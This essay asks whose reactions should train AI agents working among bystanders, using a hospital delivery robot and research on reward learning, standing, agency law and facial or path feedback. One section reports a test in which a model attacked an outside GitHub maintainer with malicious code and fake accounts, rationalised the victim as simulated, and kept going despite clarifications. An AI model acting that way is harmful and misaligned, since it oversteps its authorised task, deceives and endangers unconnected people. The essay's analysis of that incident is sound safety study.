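# Whose Reactions Should Train an AI Agent in Public: Users, Bystanders and Other Affected People

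## How people near a learning agent come to train it

A learning agent is a machine or program that changes how it acts based on the results of its earlier actions. Delivery robots, driverless cars and chat assistants can all be learning agents, and many of them now work among people who did not ask for them. Those people may step aside, complain, laugh or press a button in response. If an agent's designers train it on these reactions, the people nearby help shape how it later acts toward them and others, and someone has to decide whose reactions count and how much.

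Suppose a delivery robot carries supplies along a hospital corridor. A nurse on a surgical ward has ordered dressings and is waiting for them. A pharmacist downstairs loads the robot's drawers. A porter pushing a bed meets the robot at a corner, and a cleaner works around it. A patient two days out of surgery is practising walking with a drip stand, and a visitor is holding a small child's hand. Another patient, behind one of the doors, will never see the robot but needs the dressings.

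The nurse is currently the robot's user. She, the hospital and the company that runs the robot are among its principals, the people and organisations whose instructions it should follow. The porter, the cleaner, the walking patient, the visitor and the child are bystanders, who are near the robot but have not chosen to use it. All of these people, and the patient behind the door, are affected parties because the robot's behaviour affects their interests. A person's label can change, so the porter would become a user if he ordered a delivery an hour later.

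Robots of this kind are already in use. Diligent Robotics (2026) reports that its robot Moxi carries medications and lab samples in more than 25 U.S. hospitals and has made over 40,000 deliveries at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Its parent company, Serve Robotics, has deployed more than 2,000 robots, most visibly on city sidewalks.

### The people robotics left out

Researchers in human-robot interaction call a bystander an "incidentally copresent person", or InCoP. *The Forgotten in HRI* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, 2020), a call for workshop papers, used the term for people who do not seek out a robot but find themselves in its presence. The field had no accepted term for them at the time, according to a later workshop call, SIERA24's *Studying Incidental Encounters with Robotic Autonomy* (2024).

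The gap is largely due to research methods. Rosenthal-von der Pütten noted that the field had mostly done laboratory studies. A typical laboratory study recruits a person, puts them in front of a robot and records what happens, so everyone in the room is a user by design, and researchers encounter bystanders only when they take the robot out of the lab.

The focus on users in the field's methods carried over into its concepts. *Beyond the User* (Dobrosovestnova, Babel and Pelikan, 2025) describes the "user" as central to the field's research and maps the other positions people can occupy: around the service a robot provides, in the street it moves through, and in public debate about it. The last group includes people who have never been within sight of a robot. Even researchers who go outdoors tend to record the people who engage. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan,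 Reeves and Cantarutti) notes that studies in public favour direct and deliberate interactions, although the most common response to a robot ranges from a fleeting adjustment to virtually ignoring it. In August 2026, *FIT Guidelines* (Høystad, 2026), a set of design rules for public robots, still described incidentally copresent persons (InCoPs) as the majority of the people such robots meet and as having received relatively little attention. A designer who wants to train an agent on a passer-by's sidestep therefore has much less research to draw on than one who wants to train it on a user's rating.

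### Policy, reward and update

The terms for this kind of training come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to favour those that score well. A *policy* is the rule that assigns each situation an action, or a probability for each possible action. A *reward* is a number that scores what followed an action. An *update* is the change the learning program makes to the policy after receiving the reward. The program looks for the policy with the highest total reward over time, so whoever supplies the reward helps set the agent's aims.

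Suppose the hospital robot meets the patient with the drip stand at a narrow point. It can drive past, or stop and wait. For each option its software holds an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how well that option turns out in such a spot: 0.50 for driving past and 0.45 for waiting. The policy is to take the higher, so the robot drives past. The patient frowns and presses against the wall, and the software scores the moment as 0. The update moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the new score:

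0.50 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.50) = 0.40

The robot now ranks waiting higher. The next person at that spot, who may be the porter in a hurry, finds the robot standing still, and the nurse gets her dressings a little later. In a system that learns from thousands of encounters, one frown would rarely change the robot's choice, but it would still make waiting slightly more likely.

Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022), in *Learning on the Job*, ran a loop like this in a museum in Lincoln, England, where their robot Lindsey gave guided tours. About once a second, software used the robot's camera picture to score how engaged the visitors looked. The average score during an action, such as describing an exhibit, set the reward, and the program recomputed the policy for each new tour. Over eight weeks from December 2021, the robot learned in what order to show the exhibits and when to add a longer description.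 Visitors reached 22.8% more stops per tour than before, and the rate of completed tours rose by more than 30%. When the researchers restored the old fixed policy for two weeks, the number of stops fell to its former level, which makes it harder to attribute the gain to people's enthusiasm for going out after lockdown. The engagement score dropped during the learning period, perhaps because masks hid people's faces, so the increases in stops and completed tours are better evidence of success than the score.

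In the experiment, visitors could also no longer choose whether to hear more about an exhibit, as they could under the old policy. The learned policy automated that decision, based partly on how engaged they looked. These visitors were users, because they had at least picked a tour on the robot's touch screen. But the software scored the whole camera frame, so a person who merely stood in view could probably have changed the reward too.

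### Buttons, faces and words

The most obvious way to train an agent is through explicit feedback, a signal someone gives in order to judge it, such as a rating, an upvote or a button press. An early method called TAMER, inspired by clicker training for animals, trained agents on a person's button clicks alone. If the hospital robot's screen asks for a rating after each delivery, the company presumably wants the nurse's answer, but the visitor's child can press the same button unless the software checks who is pressing. Complaints are also explicit feedback. Høystad recommends that public robots display a phone number or other contact so that passers-by can reach someone responsible. These complaints go to a person, who decides whether anything should change. In practice, users are the easiest people to ask. Diligent Robotics credits direct feedback from nurses and pharmacy teams for the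 redesigned handles on its newest robot, and doesn't mention patients or visitors when discussing the redesign.

Implicit feedback is behaviour that an agent treats as a judgement although nobody meant it as one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, showed that faces alone can provide enough information to train an agent. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi, which earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay rose and fell with the taxi's earnings. They knew that the researchers were recording their reactions, but nobody told them to teach the agent. A neural network learned to estimate the points from the viewers' faces and head movements, and in a further test an agent used live reactions to improve its policy in real time.

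Those viewers had consented to the recording and sat alone in a room with one thing to watch. Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023) set out to study bystanders in *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*. They collected 2,452 webcam clips of 54 people watching videos, mostly of human and robot mishaps, and trained a network to detect from a viewer's face that something had gone wrong. The stated purpose is to let a robot notice its own errors. The viewers' reactions would train the robot, in the sense used here, if a designer fed each detected error back as a low reward. Other robots learn from how pedestrians change their paths to walk around them, which doesn't require reading faces.

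Words can also change an agent without any reward. Many agents now run on a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text, and store notes from past encounters to use in later ones. The visitor tells the hospital robot that her father in room 12 has finally fallen asleep and asks it to keep away. If the software stores that sentence, the robot may take a longer route on its next delivery. People with worse intentions can also influence an agent through what they tell it. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly got it to produce abusive messages.

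In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) staged scenes in which a delivery robot got stuck in front of ambiguous obstacles, such as a puddle full of leaves. A pair of lenses flipped open to reveal a screen showing what the robot could not identify, and a microphone picked up passers-by's answers. In the first days, most bystanders, whom the researchers describe as participants without obligation, walked past without paying much attention. A waving flagpole did not significantly raise the number who stopped. An operator steered the robot throughout, so the study shows who will talk to a robot but provides little evidence of what a robot would later do with their answers.

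### Changing the model or changing one memory

How far a reaction travels depends on where the agent's software puts it. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes an agent's choice of action in a form that, without its time subscripts, reads

a = π_θ(x, R(M, x), g)

Here x is what the agent has just received, such as a message or a sensor reading, and g is its current goals. M is its memory, and R is the step that looks up the relevant notes. The policy is π, and θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A bystander's reaction can change M or θ.

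A change to M affects only the agents that read that memory, so the visitor's remark about room 12 stays with one robot, or with one hospital's robots if they share notes. A change to θ affects every agent that runs the updated model. For example, Diligent Robotics says it trains one shared "World Model" in the cloud on experience from its whole fleet, then sends the result to hospitals as software updates. In *Welcoming Diligent Robotics*, Serve's chief executive, Kashani, says the goal is "one data flywheel" for sidewalks and hospitals, so an encounter with a pedestrian outside a restaurant could affect how a robot passes a patient with a drip stand. Neither announcement mentions scoring bystanders' reactions as rewards. A fleet can also use people only as examples of how crowds move, in which case they supply data but no judgement of the robot.

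Changes to an agent's stored notes are easier to find and undo than changes to its weights. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) contrasts memory held as visible, editable units with memory held in a model's parameters. The hospital can search the notes for room 12 and delete the line, but it has no comparable way to find how the patient's frown changed the weights. Du warns, however, that one bad entry in the notes can pollute an agent's behaviour for many steps, and that software which repeatedly summarises old notes tends to lose rare but important instructions. The visitor's request might therefore stay in the notes after her father leaves, or be lost before the end of the week.

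The boundary between local and shared learning is not fixed. Designers can attach a small set of extra weights to a model without altering the original ones, and that set could serve a single hospital. It matters more for bystanders that local records can also be trained into shared weights. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports training a user's stored history into a model's weights, and suggests that the natural content for them is a pattern common to many users, such as a workflow that thousands repeat, with each user's own memory layered on top. Under that design, a request that many visitors make could begin as a note on one ward and end up in every copy of the model. Someone reviewing a deployment would need to ask where reactions are stored today and what the company later does with them.

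### Teaching and being affected

Helping to train an agent does not guarantee that it will treat a person well, and people left out of training may still be protected.

People can be protected from harm by an AI agent without having helped train it. By Waymo's count, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 predicted by the benchmark for human drivers. Pedestrians benefit from that difference whether or not their own behavior was in the training data. Simple engineering can also protect people who did no training. The museum robot Lindsey has bumpers that sense collisions and two emergency buttons that cut power to its motors, and these work for visitors who never took a tour.

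People can also teach an agent without being affected by it. The 54 people in the study by Bremers and colleagues were paid about 12 dollars an hour to watch videos at home, and most of them will probably never meet a robot that learned from their reactions. Cui and colleagues had to give their viewers a stake by tying their pay to the taxi's earnings, so that a wince would correspond to a loss. No one arranges this in a hospital corridor, where a visitor may be wincing at a text message rather than at anything the agent did.

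The people in the worst position are those whose reactions train an agent to act in ways that harm them. Suppose a company rewards its delivery robot for speed and treats a clear path as a sign that all is well. A visitor pulls her child out of the way each time the robot approaches. These encounters score well, so the update makes the robot more likely to stay on course the next time it meets her.

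The patient behind the door, by contrast, depends heavily on the dressings arriving on time but gives the robot no reaction to learn from. Her interest can affect the robot's policy only if someone else builds it in.

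## Deciding who has a claim to be counted

Before the hospital can work out how to take account of the patient behind the door, it has to decide whether she counts at all. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, separates this decision from two others. His subject is AI that follows the combined ethical views of a group of people, and he argues that anyone who builds such a system must settle three things:

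- standing: who belongs to the group whose values go into the system
- measurement: how the designers find out what each member values
- aggregation: how they combine those values into a single view that can guide behaviour

Baum defines standing in terms of people's ethical views. In a corridor, an interest such as staying upright matters more often than an ethical view, so standing here means having a claim to be counted when someone sets the agent's aims.

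The separation is useful because designers can easily assume that people whose reactions can't be measured have no standing. A designer might conclude that the patient behind the door has no place in the robot's training simply because the robot never sees her react. Baum treats future generations as a similar case. Nobody can survey them, but they can still have standing if someone alive speaks for them. Conversely, a camera can measure every visitor's face without any visitor having standing.

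Designers cannot leave the learning program to decide whose reactions count, because it needs someone's reactions before it can learn anything, and whoever chose its sensors and buttons has already decided whose reactions it receives. Baum compares this with the history of voting, in which women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Similarly, if a robot polled the people in a corridor about who should count, the poll would leave out everyone elsewhere.

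Standing can also go to one group without anyone intending it. Baum's example is a self-driving car that can travel faster, which suits its occupants, or slower, which saves energy and suits almost everyone else. He cites a study in which such cars' energy efficiency varied by 13% per mile with their programming. If the car learns how to drive from the settings its occupants pick, only the occupants have standing. The same would be true of nurses if a delivery robot learned only from their ratings.

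### Only principals direct the agent

One answer is to count only the reactions of the nurse, the hospital and the company that runs the robot. This makes it easier to trace responsibility. If the robot parks in front of a fire door, a manager can find out who sent it there or who approved the software. If hundreds of visitors had shaped its habits, none of them would have to answer for the result. The limit also keeps the robot predictable for the nurse, who needs her dressings regardless of how passers-by reacted to the robot the day before. It also guards against misuse, which is easy when an agent takes direction from anyone nearby.

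Human institutions already work this way. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare software agents with human agents under agency law, the law on people who act on behalf of others. A legal agent agrees to act for a principal's benefit and under their control, and owes them loyalty. Since no instruction covers everything, the agent also has implied authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to require. An agent told to send a document overnight for no more than $100, with no courier named, may pick a $95 service over a $75 one if the cheaper one has been unreliable. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to pay the extra $50. Similarly, the nurse's order lets the robot use the lift without her having to mention it.

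Agency law also covers third parties, the people an agent deals with on the principal's behalf. It encourages agents to disclose whom they represent, so that third parties can decide whether to do business and know whom to hold liable in a dispute. A principal cannot authorise an agent to break the law, so a nurse cannot authorise a porter or a robot to shove a patient aside. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to third parties.

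These protections apply only partly to the corridor case. Riedl and Desai write about online commerce, where the third party is usually a buyer or seller who can turn down the deal. The patient with the drip stand has no deal to turn down and depends on general negligence law, under which people and their employers can be liable for careless injuries even when the person who caused them was following instructions. The risk of being sued or fined gives a human agent a reason to refuse a bad order. Software faces no such penalty, so the people who design and run it have to provide any restraint.

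The larger objection is that an agent can be lawful and loyal and still treat outsiders badly. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses "principal" more broadly than usual to include people whom a system affects. He argues that a system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly while serving one group at another's expense. One of his examples is predictive policing, which uses past arrest data to direct police work. The communities it affects most are the least able to get it corrected. In the hospital, nurses can ask for a faster robot, and the company has a commercial reason to listen. It has no such reason to listen to patients who have to press themselves against the wall, because they aren't its customers.

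### Everyone affected counts

A broader answer gives standing to every affected party. Baum connects it to the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, which American colonists expressed as "no taxation without representation". He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Another, more practical argument is that larger groups make better decisions. The walking patient, for example, knows where the handrail stops in that corridor, and the nurse does not. Baum points out that the two arguments are hard to combine, because claiming that a group decides better requires a standard of "better" that did not come from the group, and the appeal to fairness was meant to avoid imposing one.

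Political philosophers call the problem of deciding who should belong to a decision-making group the boundary problem. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argues that we usually group voters by territory or nationality because people who live together tend to affect one another's interests. If that is the reason, the proper group is everyone whose interests a decision affects.

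But whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group. Suppose the hospital is choosing a route for the robot. A route through the surgical ward affects surgical patients, and a route through the maternity ward affects new mothers. If only the people on the chosen route may vote, nobody can list the voters until the vote is over. If the surgical patients vote first, they can send the robot through the maternity ward, after which they are no longer affected.

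Goodin avoids the circularity by including everyone who might be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, but this gives almost everyone a vote on almost everything. He recognises that this is impractical and considers other options, including having groups compensate the outsiders their decisions harm.

The objection is weaker for a delivery robot than for a state. A robot's agenda is short, and a hospital can list the corridors the robot might use and the kinds of people who use them. But if the company trains one model for its whole fleet, the list grows quickly, because the group then includes everyone whom any of its robots could meet.

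Some members are hard to include even when the hospital knows who they are. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and elections exclude them. Baum thinks that excluding children may matter little as long as their parents have standing. That is less convincing for a robot, since one that an adult sees coming may startle a much shorter child. He also considers antisocial people, who might train a car to drive dangerously. To exclude them, a designer must decide who they are. Even honest views can be a weak foundation, since people can manipulate a society's values to bias the AI systems that follow them, as Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*.

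Equal standing would also give a visitor who passes the robot once as much weight as a patient who meets it every day for six weeks, even though the robot affects them differently.

### People count by what they have at stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey address that problem by proposing that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much it matters to their interests which option is chosen. If two routes are equally good for the cleaner, she has no stake in the choice between them, however often she meets the robot.

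This makes Goodin's boundary less important. Someone whom the decision barely affects has barely any say, so wrongly including or excluding them does little damage. It also helps small groups with a lot to lose. If the robot drives past without stopping, twenty visitors might each save a few seconds, while one patient might fall. With equal votes, the visitors win. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, and each vote counts in proportion to how much better it is, the option with the larger total benefit wins. Here, that is probably for the robot to stop.

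The main objection is that somebody has to measure the stakes on a common scale, and there is no obvious way to compare a fright with a late dressing. If the hospital asks people how much they stand to lose, those who exaggerate will have more influence than the many patients who play down their difficulties.

Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade. Baum imagines one person who believes that serious pollution must be forbidden, and another who believes that nobody may be forbidden to drive as they like. A system measuring the strength of these views could find that both are infinite and opposed. Designers can cap the strength of any one view, but this misrepresents the people who hold it. The same problem would arise with a patient who thinks that no machine should ever film her in a hospital gown.

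Counting by stakes also doesn't guarantee protection for any individual. If enough people save enough time, their total gain can outweigh one patient's higher risk of a fall. However accurately the hospital measures the stakes, it still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### Protection without a vote

A hospital could instead let the principals set the robot's aims while protecting everyone else with fixed limits. The robot would stop before touching anyone, never record inside a patient's room and never hold a lift needed for a patient's bed. Neither the nurse's instructions nor any amount of favourable feedback could override these limits.

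Road traffic works roughly like this. Pedestrians have no say in where a driver is going, but the driver has to stop for them. Under this arrangement, bystanders do not have to press buttons, react clearly or agree to teach anything, which suits people who mostly glance at a robot and walk on. It also covers the patient who keeps a straight face. A hostile visitor cannot train the limits away as long as those limits stay outside the part of the software that learns.

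But somebody has to write the limits. Baum notes that when designers build in a fixed ethical view, the people with standing are the ones who chose it. If the hospital and the company write the limits alone, patients depend on them to think of the right things. They will certainly think of collisions, but they may not think of the patient who stops practising her walking because she dislikes meeting the robot. Patients could help write the limits, but then they would have a say in the robot's design after all.

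Protection also means little to people who cannot enforce it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for the controls around AI agents in 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers and most of the rest technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. The tools an agent acts through were clearly visible in 40 documents, and records of what it did in 37. Only 6 documents clearly showed where someone could step in before an action, 2 how to repair the result, and 1 how a person could challenge what an agent had done.

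Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with detailed technical information, so the sample is not representative, and companies may have controls that they do not publish. But a patient cannot use a complaints procedure she cannot find. According to Shi and DiFranzo, an affected outsider may need to know only what the agent did, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get the problem put right. If the robot clips her drip stand, a robot number and a named department would give her most of this information.

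### Two companies' instructions to their models

Companies that make chat agents have had to state in writing who has standing, and their answers come closest to protection without a vote. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. A conversation can also involve other people, such as the other side in a negotiation or the author of an email that a user pastes in. Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions from these people as information, with no duty to obey them.

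Claude should still care about their wellbeing. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Anthropic also wants Claude to meet the standards of a good professional, which include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Instructions in quoted text, attached files or web pages have no authority by default. Outsiders' protection comes mainly from general rules, such as those against helping to cause serious harm and against exposing private information. OpenAI also tells models to limit unintended side effects when they take actions.

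Both companies are mainly deciding who may direct a model that is already running, which is a separate question from whose reactions should train it. The writer of a pasted email has no authority over Claude, but Anthropic could still consider that person's complaint when it trains the next version. Much of the case for obeying only principals is about who may give orders, so it is a weaker argument against counting other people in training.

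### A real person outside the task

Rules that protect outsiders work only if the agent acts on them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

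In the worst case, it searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that matched the theme of the exercise, found one run by a stranger, and submitted a change containing malicious code. It also created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting the change. A human maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it, according to an AISI account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). AISI (2026) found that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

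AISI was the model's principal in the test, and the maintainer was an affected party with no connection to it. During the exercise, Mythos 5 had called such people "personas", as if they were characters in it. This suggested a simple explanation, that the model would have left the maintainer alone if it had known the person was real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious change, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that an attack would affect real people. The researchers then let Mythos 5 continue with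 a simulated internet, in 25 runs at each of nine levels of clarification. Separately, they asked it questions about the maintainer.

After about four clarifications, most of Mythos 5's answers were that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 in place, it continued attacking in every run.

The researchers then added a section to the model's own summary telling it not to attack the maintainer and to undo what it had already done. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, down from 25 of 25. Adding facts about the victim had not reduced the attacks. The prohibition might have been more effective in the instructions, where an operator would normally put it.

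Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a file that programmers commonly keep in a project when coding with Claude. In a few answers it argued that a real stranger would have been on the exercise's list of forbidden targets. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that nobody would put an unrelated person on such a list. They suspect that training favoured whatever conclusions let the model finish its task, although they had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect.

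This weakens the case for letting only principals direct an agent. Responsibility was clear throughout, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers and investigated, but only after the model had acted against the maintainer. The model was pursuing AISI's goal through an attack that AISI had not asked for and did not want. The result does support one part of that view, because a direct order restrained the model far better than information did, although a principal can only forbid harm to people it has thought of.

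The incident also shows that if bystanders are to be protected without having a vote, a "firm" protection cannot depend on the agent recognising a real person and then choosing to hold back. In the incident, the maintainer was able to refuse the change. AISI now argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. In the hospital, a speed limit and a collision sensor that the learned policy cannot switch off would therefore be better safeguards than a line in the robot's instructions saying that patients are fragile.

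A hacking exercise is very different from an encounter in a corridor, and results vary widely between models. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and none for its Opus 5.5. Opus 5's reasoning for holding back was mostly about harm or the limits of the task, whereas Mythos 5's was mostly about practical obstacles. However, the newer Anthropic models were also more likely to suspect they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

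### Votes and protections in the hospital

The hospital can give different answers for the different kinds of decision it makes about the robot. Principals have the best claim to give orders, since someone must be responsible for where the robot goes. Everyone near the robot needs limits that hold regardless of those orders, because people who get a vote can still be outvoted. For choices within those limits, such as whether to wait for a slow walker or squeeze past, the affected parties have a good claim to be counted, and those with more at stake have a stronger one. Even if the robot never injures the patient with the drip stand, the patient may give up walking in that corridor, and no safety limit would prevent that.

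In the table, "vote" means a person's reactions or interests count when the hospital and the company set the robot's aims. "Protection" means a limit that applies whatever those aims are. "Law only" means the person has only what the general law provides.

| Party | What it stands to lose | Only principals | Everyone affected | By stakes | Protection without a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Time, and care for her patients | Vote | Vote | Vote | Both |
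| Hospital and robot company | Money, reputation, legal claims | Vote | Vote | Vote | Vote |
| Pharmacist | Time spent loading and fixing errors | Law only, unless the hospital makes her a principal | Vote | Vote | Protection |
| Porter and cleaner | Time, room to work, risk of collision | Law only | Vote | Vote | Protection |
| Walking patient | Balance, confidence, recovery | Law only | Vote | Large vote | Protection |
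| Visitor | A few seconds, her father's sleep | Law only | Vote | Small vote | Protection |
| Child | Injury or fright | Law only | Vote, through an adult | Vote, through an adult | Protection |
| Patient behind the door | Dressings on time | Law only | Vote, if someone speaks for her | Large vote, if someone speaks for her | Protection only if the limits cover late deliveries |

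## Reading what a bystander's reaction shows

For the patient with the drip stand to have a say in how the robot passes her, the hospital has to find out what she would prefer. She is unlikely to stop and rate the robot, so researchers have tried to infer people's preferences, mainly from how they walk and their facial expressions. To use such a reaction as a reward, a designer has to know that the robot caused it and whether it means the person was better or worse off. So far, the evidence that people react is much stronger than the evidence on either of these points.

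### How far the robot moves people off their path

Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SACSoN*, asked whether a pedestrian would have walked the same way if the robot had not intruded. They call the difference the counterfactual perturbation, because it compares what the person does with what they would have done otherwise. Their training program estimates it in four steps:

1. It finds a pedestrian in the robot's camera pictures and works out where that person has just been walking.
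2. A prediction model takes the person's recent path, the robot's recent path and the robot's planned movement, and predicts where the person will be at each of the next eight time steps.
3. The same model predicts the person's path again with the planned movement set to zero, as if the robot had stopped to give way.
4. The program takes the distance between the two predicted positions at each step, squares it, and averages the eight results.

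If sᵢ is the person's predicted position at step i with the robot stopped, and mᵢ is the predicted position with the robot moving as planned, then

perturbation = (1/8) × Σ (sᵢ − mᵢ)²

The program adjusts the robot's driving policy to reduce this number. It balances the perturbation against other penalties, including those for colliding, failing to reach the goal and entering people's personal space, which the researchers set at 0.45 metres.

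Suppose the patient would walk straight on if the robot waited. If it keeps coming, the model predicts that she will be 0.3 metres closer to the wall in four of the eight steps. The perturbation is

(4 × 0.3² + 4 × 0²) / 8 = 0.045

Hirose and colleagues multiply this term by 10, so the encounter adds 0.45 to the robot's total penalty. Because the formula squares each displacement, a single displacement of 0.6 metres would add as much as those four smaller ones combined. The formula compares positions at the same moment, so the penalty also rises when a patient keeps to her line but slows down.

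The program compares two predictions rather than scoring an actual sidestep, so the measure is only as good as the prediction model, which needs many examples of people close to robots. Hirose and colleagues collected these examples by running robots built on a Roomba vacuum cleaner base in five office environments. Over 24 days they recorded 75 hours of driving and more than 4,000 interactions with people. For half of this data, they trained the robot to approach pedestrians on the way to its goal. Some people therefore had a robot steer towards them so that later robots could learn to avoid disturbing people. A university ethics committee decided that the study was not research with human subjects. The approach improved the model's predictions. Its mean squared error was 0.0084 with this data, compared with 0.0099 with data from a robot that did not seek people out.

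The researchers then compared three driving policies, each on 15 runs with a real robot. "New costs" in the table means the perturbation and personal-space costs together.

| Policy | Training data | Runs that reached the goal | Collisions with pedestrians | Time in personal space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new costs | Robot approached people | 12 | 20 | 85 seconds |
| With the new costs | Robot did not approach people | 10 | 8 | 85 seconds |
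| With the new costs | Robot approached people | 15 | 1 | 58 seconds |

Seventeen people, 80% of them students, also walked around the robot under each policy without knowing which one it was using. They rated the policy in the bottom row best on all four questions about its behaviour.

These improvements are large, but the perturbation cost may not have caused them. Hirose and colleagues added it together with the personal-space cost and did not report a test of either alone. They had also asked the pedestrians to walk around the robot, so these people were more attentive to it than a porter delivering a bed would be. The outcomes in the table do not include the perturbation itself, which nobody can observe directly because a person walks only one of the two paths.

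### What the path measure misses

Comparing the robot's plan with a stopped robot misses the disruption a parked robot causes. If the robot stays parked beside the handrail, its planned movement is zero, so the model makes the same prediction twice and the perturbation is zero, however far the patient has to walk around it. Compared with an empty corridor, she might be 0.5 metres off her line in six of the eight steps. That would give a perturbation of about 0.19, or a cost of 1.9, roughly four times the cost of the sidestep above.

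Hirose and colleagues note that designers could compare the robot's plan with having no robot there, but say they compared it with a stopped robot for simplicity. Their other costs encourage the robot to keep moving and keep its distance, but the perturbation cost doesn't penalize it for waiting in a bad place.

When several people are in view, the training program counts only the nearest one who is moving. If the porter is moving and closer to the robot, the robot gets no penalty for making the patient swerve. She also doesn't count if she has pressed herself against the wall to let the robot through, because she is standing still. Hirose and colleagues acknowledge that their robot learned only simple interactions and that handling groups of people will require a better objective.

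A more gradual problem is that the model learns what is normal from people who already share a building with a robot. If patients now walk close to the wall because robots use the middle of the corridor, both predictions will probably place them by the wall and differ little. Patients who have stopped walking there won't appear in the data.

Even an accurate perturbation measures distance rather than harm. Moving 30 centimetres is trivial for the visitor, but it could take the patient out of reach of the handrail. The squaring also removes direction, so a child who runs over to look at the robot counts as much as one who backs away the same distance.

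Some designers avoid these problems by not interpreting reactions. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that keeps learning after its initial training. It earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.25 for a collision, with a smaller penalty for passing within 0.2 metres of someone. It can also lose 0.25 for breaking a local convention, such as keeping to the left. A program can check all of this without guessing what anyone intended. But the robot loses no points if a pedestrian jumps aside and that leaves a gap of 0.3 metres. The researchers used simulated pedestrians even in their trials with a physical robot, so their results show that the robot can learn such rules, but not how people would feel about it.

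### Teaching a program to read faces

A person's face might reveal what they think of the robot as well as where they are. In an early study, *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) had 11 people teach the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance, to a small humanoid robot programmed to get part of it wrong. People frowned an average of 0.53 times during each incorrect stretch of the dance and 0.21 times during each correct one. But they also smiled about twice as often during the incorrect stretches. Three people hardly reacted to anything. Another frowned, sighed, closed their eyes and looked away, then told the robot that it had danced correctly.

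Given such results, a designer can't safely decide in advance that a smile is worth +1 and a frown −1. Cui and colleagues, who filmed people watching a simulated taxi, instead trained a neural network to interpret reactions. During training, people watch an agent do a task for which the researchers know the score, and the network learns which reactions go with which scores. During deployment, people watch an agent whose score the program doesn't know, and the program uses the network's estimates instead. The network's only input is the reactions, so designers can in principle reuse it for a different task.

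Six of the researchers first tried to interpret the reactions themselves. They watched the viewers' faces next to a version of the taxi game in which coloured squares hid what each object was, then tried to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst. Five did better than guessing on average, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. So the faces contained usable information, but even people who knew the game well found it hard to extract.

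The trained network did better than chance on new footage of the same 17 viewers. Cui and colleagues then tried it live with ten new people. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi did better than one that acted at random. However, only three sessions made the program confident in a ranking that put picking up passengers first. The sessions were informal, with unpaid friends of the researchers watching at home during the pandemic, so they are weak evidence either way.

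The researchers also adapted the network to a robot arm that sorted drinks cans from other objects. Using the combined reactions of 14 of the original viewers, it ranked eight recordings of the arm from best to worst. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would give. This is encouraging for a hospital that wants to use a network trained elsewhere, although this network's training had included these viewers' faces.

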